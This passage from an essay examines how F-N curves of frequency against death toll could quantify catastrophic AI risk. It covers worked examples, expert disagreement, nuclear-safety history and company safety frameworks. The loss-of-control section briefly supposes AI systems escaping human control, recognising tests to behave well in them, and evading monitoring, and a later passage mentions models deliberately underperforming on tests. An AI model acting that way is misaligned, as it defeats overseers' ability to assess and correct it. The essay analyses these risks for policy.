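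Even without AI, the value at 10,000 deaths is 1,500 times what the British line allows. A limit on AI therefore has to apply to what AI adds, which is the difference between the two columns. This difference can rise as the number of deaths increases, which an ordinary F-N curve can never do. For example, if AI made attacks no more frequent but doubled their death toll from 50 to 100, the difference would be zero up to 50 deaths and positive from 51 to 100. A developer should publish both curves and not just the difference.

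### Other biological models

Several other biological models lack one of the parts that a curve needs. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) takes a language model's instructions for building a weapon, estimates each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar examples, and simulates the whole chain many times. But it uses a single value for the harm, the expected casualties of comparable past weapons. For the number of attempts, it uses FBI figures on mass murders. These are a poor guide to how many people would try to make a biological weapon, because most mass murderers use guns and have no interest in biology.

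*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same basic formula as SaferAI. For biological attacks, it calculates only the probability of success and gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm, so it doesn't estimate deaths. Its treatment of alternative routes is still useful. If attackers can try two ways to complete a step, each with a 10 percent chance of success, they succeed 19 percent of the time. A safeguard that halves the chance on one route lowers this to 14.5 percent, a reduction of about a quarter.

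*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses British intelligence's standard probability terms to rate how smaller wars would affect terrorism. It finds, for example, that more such wars are "likely or probable" to raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This rating can't be plotted on a graph because it covers whether the harm will rise but not its size. The caution is understandable, since the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find it hard even to set a credible baseline, because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill comes from practice rather than written instructions.

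### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has identified three ways people could use its AI model to kill many others. The developer counts only attacks that would have failed, or never started, without the model.

| Scenario | Attempts a year | Chance of success at each step | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that blacks out a region | 10 | Break in 20%, reach the control systems 10%, keep the power off for days 10% | 0.02 |
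| Poison gas attack | 0.5 | Make the gas 10%, avoid arrest 40%, release it in a crowd 20% | 0.004 |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.01 | Get the materials 10%, build the virus 1%, avoid arrest 50%, virus spreads 20% | 0.000001 |

The developer gives each scenario three possible death tolls instead of one:

| Scenario | Mild case | Middle case | Severe case | Average deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year |
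|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 20 (50%) | 100 (40%) | 1,500 (10%) | 200 | 4.0 |
| Poison gas | 5 (50%) | 50 (45%) | 2,000 (5%) | 125 | 0.5 |
| Epidemic | 40,000 (50%) | 600,000 (30%) | 19 million (20%) | 4 million | 4.0 |

To get F(1,000), the developer adds up the attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. These are a tenth of the blackouts, a twentieth of the gas attacks and all of the epidemics:

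F(1,000) = 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.05 + 0.000001 = 0.002201

The same sum at the other death tolls gives this curve:

| Deaths, N or more | F per year | About once in | Multiple of the British line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022001 | 45 years | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.002201 | 450 years | 220 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 2 million years | 5 |
| 10 million | 0.0000002 | 5 million years | 200 |

The curve drops steeply between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths because blackouts and gas attacks never kill more than 2,000 people and epidemics are very rare. It is above the British limit at all four points.

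If the developer had used only the average death toll for each scenario, expected deaths would still be 8.5 a year, but the curve would be wrong. Every blackout would kill exactly 200 people and every gas attack 125. Only epidemics would reach 1,000 deaths, and F(1,000) would be one in a million a year, 2,200 times too low. F(10 million) would be zero, because the average epidemic kills 4 million.

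A simulation would have to run for a long time to reproduce this curve. Ten million simulated years would contain about 200,000 blackouts but only about ten epidemics, with a 14 percent chance that none of them killed 19 million people. In 500 million years there would be about 100 epidemics of that size, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10 percent. The formula is quicker when there are only three independent scenarios. The simulation is useful when scenarios affect each other, for example if a blackout makes it harder to contain an epidemic.

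### Two safeguards with the same expected deaths

Suppose the developer can add only one of two safeguards. The first makes the model refuse more questions about viruses, which halves the chance that an attacker manages to build one, from 1 to 0.5 percent. The second makes it refuse more requests for hacking tools, which halves the chance that an attacker breaks into a power company, from 20 to 10 percent. Because the probabilities of a scenario's steps multiply, halving any one of them halves the scenario's frequency.

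| | No new safeguard | Virus safeguard | Hacking safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(10) | 0.022001 | 0.0220005 | 0.012001 |
| F(1,000) | 0.002201 | 0.0022005 | 0.001201 |
| F(100,000) | 0.0000005 | 0.00000025 | 0.0000005 |
| F(10 million) | 0.0000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000002 |
| Expected deaths a year | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Both safeguards prevent two expected deaths a year. The hacking safeguard nearly halves the frequencies on the left side of the curve but doesn't change the tail, while the virus safeguard halves the frequencies in the tail and has almost no effect on the left side. Someone who counts every death equally has no reason to prefer either safeguard, but a government that wants to cap the frequency of disasters with millions of deaths should choose the virus safeguard.

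A safeguard can also reduce deaths per event. If faster detection halved the death toll of every epidemic, expected deaths would again fall to 6.5. F(10 million) would drop to zero, because the worst epidemic would now kill 9.5 million people, but F(9 million) would not change. Developers should publish the whole curve, because reporting F at only a few death tolls could make such a safeguard look better than it is.

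The choice between the safeguards is this close only because the example assumes such a rare epidemic. Righetti estimates that AI could add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, which is 9,000 times the frequency in the example. At that rate, epidemics would cause 36,000 expected deaths a year, and the hacking safeguard would reduce total expected deaths by less than 0.01%.

### Why loss of control is hardest to plot

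The example leaves out the possibility that the AI system itself escapes human control and kills people. SaferAI intends its method to cover this risk too, but has tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and several parts of the method are hard to apply to loss of control.

The first difficulty is finding a baseline. SaferAI starts from attacks that already happen and estimates how much AI would change them. The baseline for loss of control over AI is zero, because it can't happen without AI, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Murray and colleagues run into this problem even with cyberattacks. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, an analyst has to invent the number of future attempts instead of adjusting a known one. Murray and colleagues say entirely new kinds of threat would need a different approach.

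It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. Police and intelligence agencies know of terrorists who tried to make weapons and failed, which gives analysts some idea of how often people try and where they get stuck. There is no comparable record of AI systems that tried to cause mass deaths. Smaller incidents, such as a system getting around a restriction during a test, could help analysts estimate how likely the early steps of a scenario are, but not whether people could still stop a system that had spread to thousands of computers. Tests may not help much with that either, since a system capable of escaping might also recognise a test and behave well in it.

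Copies of a model share the same flaws, so an analyst also cannot treat each copy as a separate attempt. A million copies may all be safe or all be dangerous. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, and that a flawed model has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 0.5 percent. Treating this as a constant yearly rate would give an 18 percent chance over 40 years. The correct answer is about 1 percent, because a model without the flaw never causes the catastrophe.

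In this case, five years without a catastrophe is reassuring, because the chance that the model has the flaw falls to 0.03 percent. But that result applies only to this model, and developers replace their models much sooner. It also assumes that a flawed model would act at the first opportunity instead of waiting until it was more likely to succeed.

The death toll is just as hard to estimate. Some people expect it to be close to all or nothing, because a system can do only limited damage while people can shut it down, and once they can't, nothing may stop it from killing everyone. Others can reply that a system might do great harm before people regained control, for instance by disabling hospitals and power grids, or that an escaped system might have no reason to kill anybody. The disagreement matters because a scenario with many intermediate outcomes would probably produce smaller accidents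 first, which analysts could learn from, while an all-or-nothing scenario would give no such warning.

Suppose the developer in the example adds a loss-of-control scenario that kills all 8 billion people with a chance of 1 in 100 million a year, the looser of Russell's two ceilings. The scenario adds 80 expected deaths a year, nine times as many as the other three scenarios together, but it raises F(10 million) by only 5 percent and F at smaller death tolls by even less. The main change to the curve is a long flat stretch from 19 million to 8 billion deaths, where it used to be zero. A table that stopped at 10 million deaths would leave out 90 percent of the expected deaths.

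Nearly everything depends on one number, the height of that flat stretch. The developer can still break the scenario into steps: whether the model could escape, whether it would try, whether the monitoring would miss it, whether people would fail to stop it, and how many would die. Readers could then see which step they disagree with. But the probabilities would mostly be personal judgments, so the developer should draw this part of the curve in a different style from the rest.

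An F-N graph also cannot show a loss of control that kills nobody. If AI systems permanently took over all important decisions but left everyone alive, N would be zero, and the curve would look the same as if nothing had happened.

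## How uncertain the tail would be

A single F-N curve shows how much the death toll varies by chance from one event to the next, but not how wrong the analyst may be about the curve. For an AI model, that error could be large, especially in the tail.

Nobody can repeat an AI disaster many times to learn its frequency. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons why people know so little about AI risk. Outside researchers usually can't examine a model's weights. Developers have no blueprint for predicting its behaviour, because they fit billions of numbers to data instead of designing the parts.

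### Families of curves

An analyst can show this ignorance with a family of curves, one for each set of assumptions. Whole curves are hard to compare, as *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) notes, so it helps to mark the median, the mean, and a band that contains 90 percent of the curves.

The mean and the median can be very far apart in the tail. Suppose a developer asks ten experts to draw a curve for its AI model. Nine draw the same curve, and the tenth thinks very large disasters are much more likely:

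| Deaths, N or more | Nine experts | Tenth expert | Median | Mean | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 a year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 43 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 480 | 21 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The mean in the last row is

(9 × 0.000001 + 1 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.0010009

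The nine experts together contribute less than a thousandth of this mean. It would hardly move if they all changed their estimates to 1 in a billion. Without the tenth expert, the mean would have been 1 in a million.

An official who gives each of the ten experts a one in ten chance of being right should put the probability of the disaster at the mean of their estimates, about 1 in 1,000 a year, even though the mean looks like a poor summary of them. If she used the median, she would be planning as if the tenth expert were certainly wrong. She also needs the mean to calculate expected deaths.

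Another drawback of medians is that their sum can be far from the median of the experts' totals. Suppose ten experts assess six scenarios, and for each scenario a different expert says 1 in 100 while the other nine say 1 in a million. The six medians add up to 6 in a million. But six of the ten experts each give one scenario a 1 in 100 chance, so the median of their totals is about 1 in 100. A developer who built an F-N curve by adding up median frequencies could therefore report a risk more than a thousand times lower than most of its own experts believe.

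The uncertainty band usually widens toward the tail, as in *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which combines 324 weighted sets of assumptions to estimate how often an electricity grid's frequency will fall below various levels. The top of the 90 percent band is 19 times as high as the bottom for a fall to 49.5 hertz, and 238 times as high for a rarer fall to 48.8 hertz. The method comes from earthquake hazard analysis, where the mean is the regulatory standard, but the paper recommends the median for explaining results to the public because a few extreme assumptions can pull the mean up.

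Similarly, in SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of how much AI would help attackers spread further apart as the test tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable models. A developer should publish both the mean and the median, and say which assumptions make them differ.

### The reactor study's error bounds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 drew a single curve for 100 reactors. According to its summary, they would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and a factor of four for the death tolls. The estimate of once in a million years could therefore be anywhere from once in 200,000 years to once in 5 million.

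In 1977 the Commission asked seven experts, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the general method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated" and thought a factor of five was too small, but they had no better number.

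In one of their examples, the study's analysts needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a reactor, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times, so if the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, all three would fail once in a million times. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two probabilities (the square root of their product) and got 1 in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended giving only an upper and a lower bound in such cases.

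The error in the result may have been much smaller than this suggests. The Commission's staff knew of one shutdown system that had failed a test in 659 reactor-years of experience. Lewis and colleagues used this to estimate that such a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's estimate. But nobody could have known from the study's calculation that its estimate was this close.

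Lewis made the same distinction on television, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The interviewer asked whether he meant that the findings might be right but that there was no way to check, and Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of the Executive Summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public read. They called it "a poor description of the contents" because it played down both the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. Some readers had also mistaken the study's medians for means, which made reactors look safer than the analysts had calculated.

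The nuclear industry partly disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four.

The Commission agreed with the review. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the Executive Summary (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, and told its staff to indicate the wide uncertainty whenever they compared the study's curves with other risks. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accidents if they took the criticisms into account.

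Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island showed why that exception was worthwhile. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and both played a part in the accident. The study had been useful for deciding what to fix, even though nobody could rely on its total. Official commissions then called for more risk assessment, and in 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor covering five plants and had outside experts review it.

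### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A wider band covers the errors that analysts know they might have made, but not a mistake in the theory behind all the curves or a bug in the program that drew them. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that for very small probabilities, such errors matter more than the calculated result.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report gives only the probability of X if A is true. What readers want to know is the probability of X, which is

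P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 1 in a million to the reader's estimate, which should be about 1,000 times higher than the report's.

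The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the right dose.

Physicists make such mistakes too. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. Their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released the energy of 15 million tons. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

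The bound on the collider's chance of destroying the Earth, 1 in 500 million a year, took about 30 steps to derive. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument fails somewhere. The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see, but people could only observe a universe in which their own planet had survived. Two researchers corrected this after the collider had been running for five years. The new bound, which nobody knew when the collider started, was even lower, at 1 in a trillion a year.

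*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40 that a larger collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that the reasoning behind such an estimate is wrong must be vastly higher, which makes a number that small almost irrelevant.

### A floor under the curve

The second term of the formula sets a floor. However small a frequency the developer reports, a reader can't reasonably believe a value below

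floor = P(not A) × P(X | not A)

The invented AI model from the worked example had a 1 in 5 million chance per year of causing 10 million or more deaths. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the developer's risk model has a serious flaw, and that in that case such a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. The floor is then 1 in 100,000:

| Reported frequency of 10 million or more deaths | What the reader should believe |
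|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 in 98,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The last two reports differ by a factor of 200, but the reader should believe almost the same thing after either one, because the exact height of the curve below the floor carries practically no information. The left side of the curve is unaffected, since the same model's 1 in 45 chance per year of an event with ten or more deaths is far above any plausible floor.

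The floor also limits what a developer can prove. The British line's limit for killing everyone is 1 in 800 billion a year. To get the floor below that, a reader would need to put the chance of a flaw in the risk model and the yearly chance of extinction given a flaw at about 1 in a million each. Nobody could justify such confidence in a risk model for AI. A developer should therefore end the solid line at the floor and write next to it that the frequency is "at most" this high if the assumptions about flaws are right.

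Choosing the floor takes judgment. To estimate P(X | not A), readers can ask what frequency they would have guessed without seeing the report. People who worry a lot about AI will choose a higher number than people who don't, and the report can't resolve their disagreement because P(X | not A) assumes the report is wrong.

Safeguards can still be worth comparing below the floor. The virus safeguard in the worked example halved the calculated frequency of epidemics. It would still halve the true frequency if the developer had assumed far too few attackers, but it would achieve little if attackers could easily get around the refusals. The developer should therefore check whether a safeguard would work if the main assumptions were wrong.

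### Replies to the argument

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, uncertainty can lower a probability as well as raise it. But if a reported probability is 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so an error is far more likely to mean that the risk was underestimated.

The floor can be very low when a process is simple and people have seen it many times. A lottery company, for example, can rely on a ticket's 1 in 10 million chance of winning because it knows how the draw works and can check the results of many draws. An AI model helping someone start an epidemic is not a simple process, and people have not seen it happen many times.

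If a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to stop an activity, the argument might also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same objection, usually called "Pascal's mugging", and answers that it doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That answer works against someone who accepts those probabilities, but someone who thinks the true chance is 1 in a billion can still object that the floor lets critics stop any new technology by saying they don't trust the calculation. The critics should at least have to describe how the catastrophe could happen, which they can do for engineered viruses but not for pencils.

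A developer can lower the floor with independent arguments. Physicists did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, giving three arguments that would all have to fail before the collider became dangerous. They argued first that the black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being harmed. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

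A developer could likewise argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help build a virus, and that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the two were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000, and the floor in the example would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. But if both rely on the same tests, and the model can deliberately underperform on them, they could fail together, which is the same difficulty the reactor analysts had with their control rods.

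Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more common disasters. This would test the left side of an F-N curve. But in the worked example the left side came from blackouts and the right side from epidemics, so a correct forecast of blackouts would be little evidence that the model forecasts epidemics correctly.

The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are, and that readers should then take the reported probability of 1 in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that the probability is 1 in a million still raises the overall probability to about 1 in 10 million.

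### Forecasts on one graph

Forecasters' estimates give some idea of how wide the band for AI would be today. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected models to pass that test only after 2030, although one model already had.

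The second figure is close to Righetti's 1.0 percent, although his covers fewer kinds of attacker and also counts smaller epidemics. He also relied partly on expert opinion, so the two estimates are not independent.

An older tournament by the same institute shows much more disagreement. From June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests) estimated various risks up to 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives their medians for engineered pathogens. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

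To convert a probability p over 78 years into a yearly rate, use

rate = −ln(1 − p) / 78

The conversion keeps the forecasters in the same order, so it is valid for medians but not for means. It gives only the average rate for the period, and some forecasters may have expected most of the danger to fall in a few decades.

| Who estimated, and what | Deaths, N or more | Median answer | Yearly rate |
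|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, epidemic in 2028 | 100,000 | 0.3% in the year | 1 in 330 |
| Experts, the same with more capable AI | 100,000 | 1.5% in the year | 1 in 67 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 800 million | 0.8% by 2100 | 1 in 9,700 |
| Biorisk experts, catastrophe | 800 million | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 8 billion | 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 780,000 |
| Biorisk experts, extinction | 8 billion | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,800 |

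These are estimates of the total danger from such pathogens, and only the difference between the first two rows isolates what AI adds.

The two groups' probability estimates in the tournament differed by a factor of less than four for catastrophe but by a factor of 100 for extinction. On logarithmic axes, the slope between these two points is about −1.9 for the superforecasters and about −0.5 for the experts. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed 800 million people, extinction would account for 11 percent of the expected deaths from these disasters by the superforecasters' estimates and 83 percent by the experts'. A government that believed the superforecasters would prepare mainly for a severe epidemic with survivors, while one that believed the experts would give priority to preventing extinction.

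The experts predicted more biological weapons attacks that would kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that would kill at least 100,000. Multiplying one group's curve by a constant therefore wouldn't reproduce the other's.

Prediction markets could provide another set of points. *The curve of AI death* set up several markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. Each market is a bet on whether AI would cause at least a given number of deaths, and corresponds to one point on an F-N curve. The prices should never rise as the number of deaths increases, because traders could profit from the inconsistency.

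In a market on extinction, people who bet "yes" can never collect their winnings and people who bet "no" have to wait years for a small profit, so the price works more like an opinion poll. Markets on moderate death tolls reduce the first problem, but traders still have to agree on which deaths AI caused. Someone asked how one market would resolve if a laboratory used AI to design a virus that escaped and killed more than 10 million people. The market's author hadn't decided, but thought it would depend partly on how much the AI had contributed to the virus and how careless the staff had been. Until the rules cover such cases, nobody can convert the market prices into frequencies of deaths caused by AI.

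## Whether developers should report such curves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat the risk from a model as intolerable. Koessler and colleagues point out that the companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Most of those that have published thresholds chose capabilities. They describe what a model must be able to do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon, before they add safeguards or stop. They don't state how often they expect such a model to lead to deaths, or how many people would die.

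### What companies report now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies from 0 to 100 percent, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest scores for setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept, were 22 percent for Meta and 16 percent for OpenAI. No company stated a tolerance that combined a severity with a probability, and none published probabilities for its risk scenarios.

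Some companies did give a severity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, which gives a value of N on an F-N graph but no value of F. Google DeepMind gave neither value. It linked its capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term, and it declined to set a limit for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

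All six authors worked at SaferAI and based their criteria on an earlier proposal that three of them helped write, so the low scores partly reflect how strict SaferAI's standards are. They also read only the published policies, and companies may have unpublished estimates. But even a more lenient scorer would not have found a published tolerance with both a severity and a probability.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published new documents. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". However, the risk tiers for this decision describe the model's abilities, and OpenAI's account of how it accepts risks contains no probability.

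The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy's list of required contents doesn't include a frequency or a number of deaths, so a report could describe a risk only as "low" and still meet the requirements.

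### Numbers of deaths already in use

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature first chose 100 people for its RAISE Act and later amended the law to follow California's more closely. Each such number is a possible N for a developer to report on:

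| Source | Level of harm | British line at that number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| California law | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | 1 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 1 in 200,000 |
| Anthropic, on novel biological weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | 1 in 2 billion |

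The last column takes "thousands" to mean 2,000 and COVID-19 to mean 20 million deaths, and treats everyone harmed as having died. The highest level is 400,000 times the lowest, so two companies that both report a low risk of severe harm may mean very different things. A single company can also use more than one level. OpenAI adopted 50 in its governance framework, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the level at thousands of casualties, the foundation of its approach.

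California's threshold of 50 deaths happens to match the one HSE chose for chemical sites. A regulator could therefore compare a developer's F(50) with an existing official criterion without extrapolating to a different number of deaths, although HSE meant its criterion for a single industrial site.

Before asking for reports, the regulator would have to decide whether N includes the injured. A poison gas attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would meet California's definition because it harmed 60 people, but it would fall short of the 50 deaths OpenAI names in its governance framework. Counting deaths alone would make the curves easier to compare with those for other industries.

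European rules already allow developers to report an F-N curve, but don't require one. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the result in numbers or words, as a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. A developer could therefore submit a rating such as "moderate" instead of a full curve.

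### Comparing developers

A regulator could require every frontier AI developer to report each year how often it expects its models to contribute to events that kill at least 50, 1,000 and 1 million people, and to report the chance of human extinction separately. The simplest reason for such a rule is that readers could compare the answers.

Developers can't report such curves today, partly because they measure risk against different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some companies compare a model with human performance, while others use an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. When OpenAI judges how much a model helps novices make weapons, its baseline is the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models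 of 2023.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a growing risk. If each new model raises the yearly frequency of disasters by 10 percent, a company could truthfully call every release a small change, but after 20 releases the frequency would be 6.7 times as high. A developer required to report F(50) every year against a fixed baseline would reveal the whole increase.

The regulator would have to choose that baseline carefully. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include existing AI systems, and if so, whose. If each company may assume that its competitors will release dangerous models anyway, each can call its own added risk small, and they can all behave recklessly. Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

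A common unit also helps a company compare its own risks. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may look equally strict and still allow very different numbers of deaths. If the company estimates frequencies and death tolls for both, it can see where another safeguard would prevent more deaths. Koessler and colleagues note that this comparison requires only the estimates, not a limit.

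The comparison fails if developers make different assumptions about the same facts. The worked example of an AI model assumed 0.01 attempts a year to cause an engineered epidemic. A rival that assumed 0.0001 would report a frequency a hundred times lower for an identical model. Governments can better estimate the number of attempts, because intelligence agencies track would-be attackers. Developers know more about their models' abilities and how people use them. A regulator could therefore supply estimates of attempts and death tolls, and ask each developer only for the chance that an attacker using its model completes each step. Differences between the curves would then come mostly from the models, their safeguards and the quality of the tests.

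This would repeat the Dutch method of fixing most of the inputs, which made results uniform but hid how uncertain they were. The regulator should therefore publish a range for its own inputs and revise them without waiting for a change in the law.

### What one severity level hides

California's definition puts an attack that kills 60 people in the same class as a pandemic. In the worked example, F(50), the frequency of events with 50 or more deaths, was 0.012001 a year, almost all of it from blackouts and gas attacks. If the developer released a new version that doubled the frequency of epidemics, F(50) would rise only to 0.012002, a change too small to notice. Yet expected deaths would rise from 8.5 to 12.5 a year, and F(1 million) would double from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2.5 million.

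Reporting only risks above a high severity level leaves out the less severe end of the curve. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Readers would learn little from an analysis of those risks alone about attacks that kill a few hundred people. Yet such attacks are likely to be more frequent and would give early evidence on whether the analysis is right.

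If a developer reported expected deaths alongside F(50), readers could tell that something had changed, but not whether it was the number of large blackouts or the danger of a pandemic. They could tell which if the developer also reported a third number from further along the curve.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

When a company releases a model, it accepts some risk on behalf of people who had no say. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set a limit on that risk, and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. They also want the limit set in advance, since a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable.

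Companies do change their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, left them out. Companies rarely explain such changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI removed them because of the test results.

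Competition also makes it hard for a company to keep a strict limit by itself. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in 2026, arguing that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development. It now recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. A limit that binds all developers would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least in countries that enforce it.

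Reporting a curve separates the estimate of a risk from the judgment of whether it is acceptable. When a company writes that a model provides no "meaningful" help to attackers, readers can't tell whether it thinks the help is small or thinks the resulting deaths are tolerable. If it reports a frequency, they can apply their own limit. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, limits on the frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. Calculation can't settle where in that range the limit should be, so a government that answers to voters should decide.

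The company would still produce the estimate, however, and could use it to get the answer it wants.

### Unreliable estimates

Koessler and colleagues consider the unreliability of risk estimates the main argument against basing decisions on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, also considers limits based on such estimates hard to implement at present. A precise-looking number could make this problem worse if politicians quote it without its range, as happened with the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

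Defenders of capability thresholds can add that tests of a model are more reliable than forecasts of deaths. A company can also be cautious without any forecast. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

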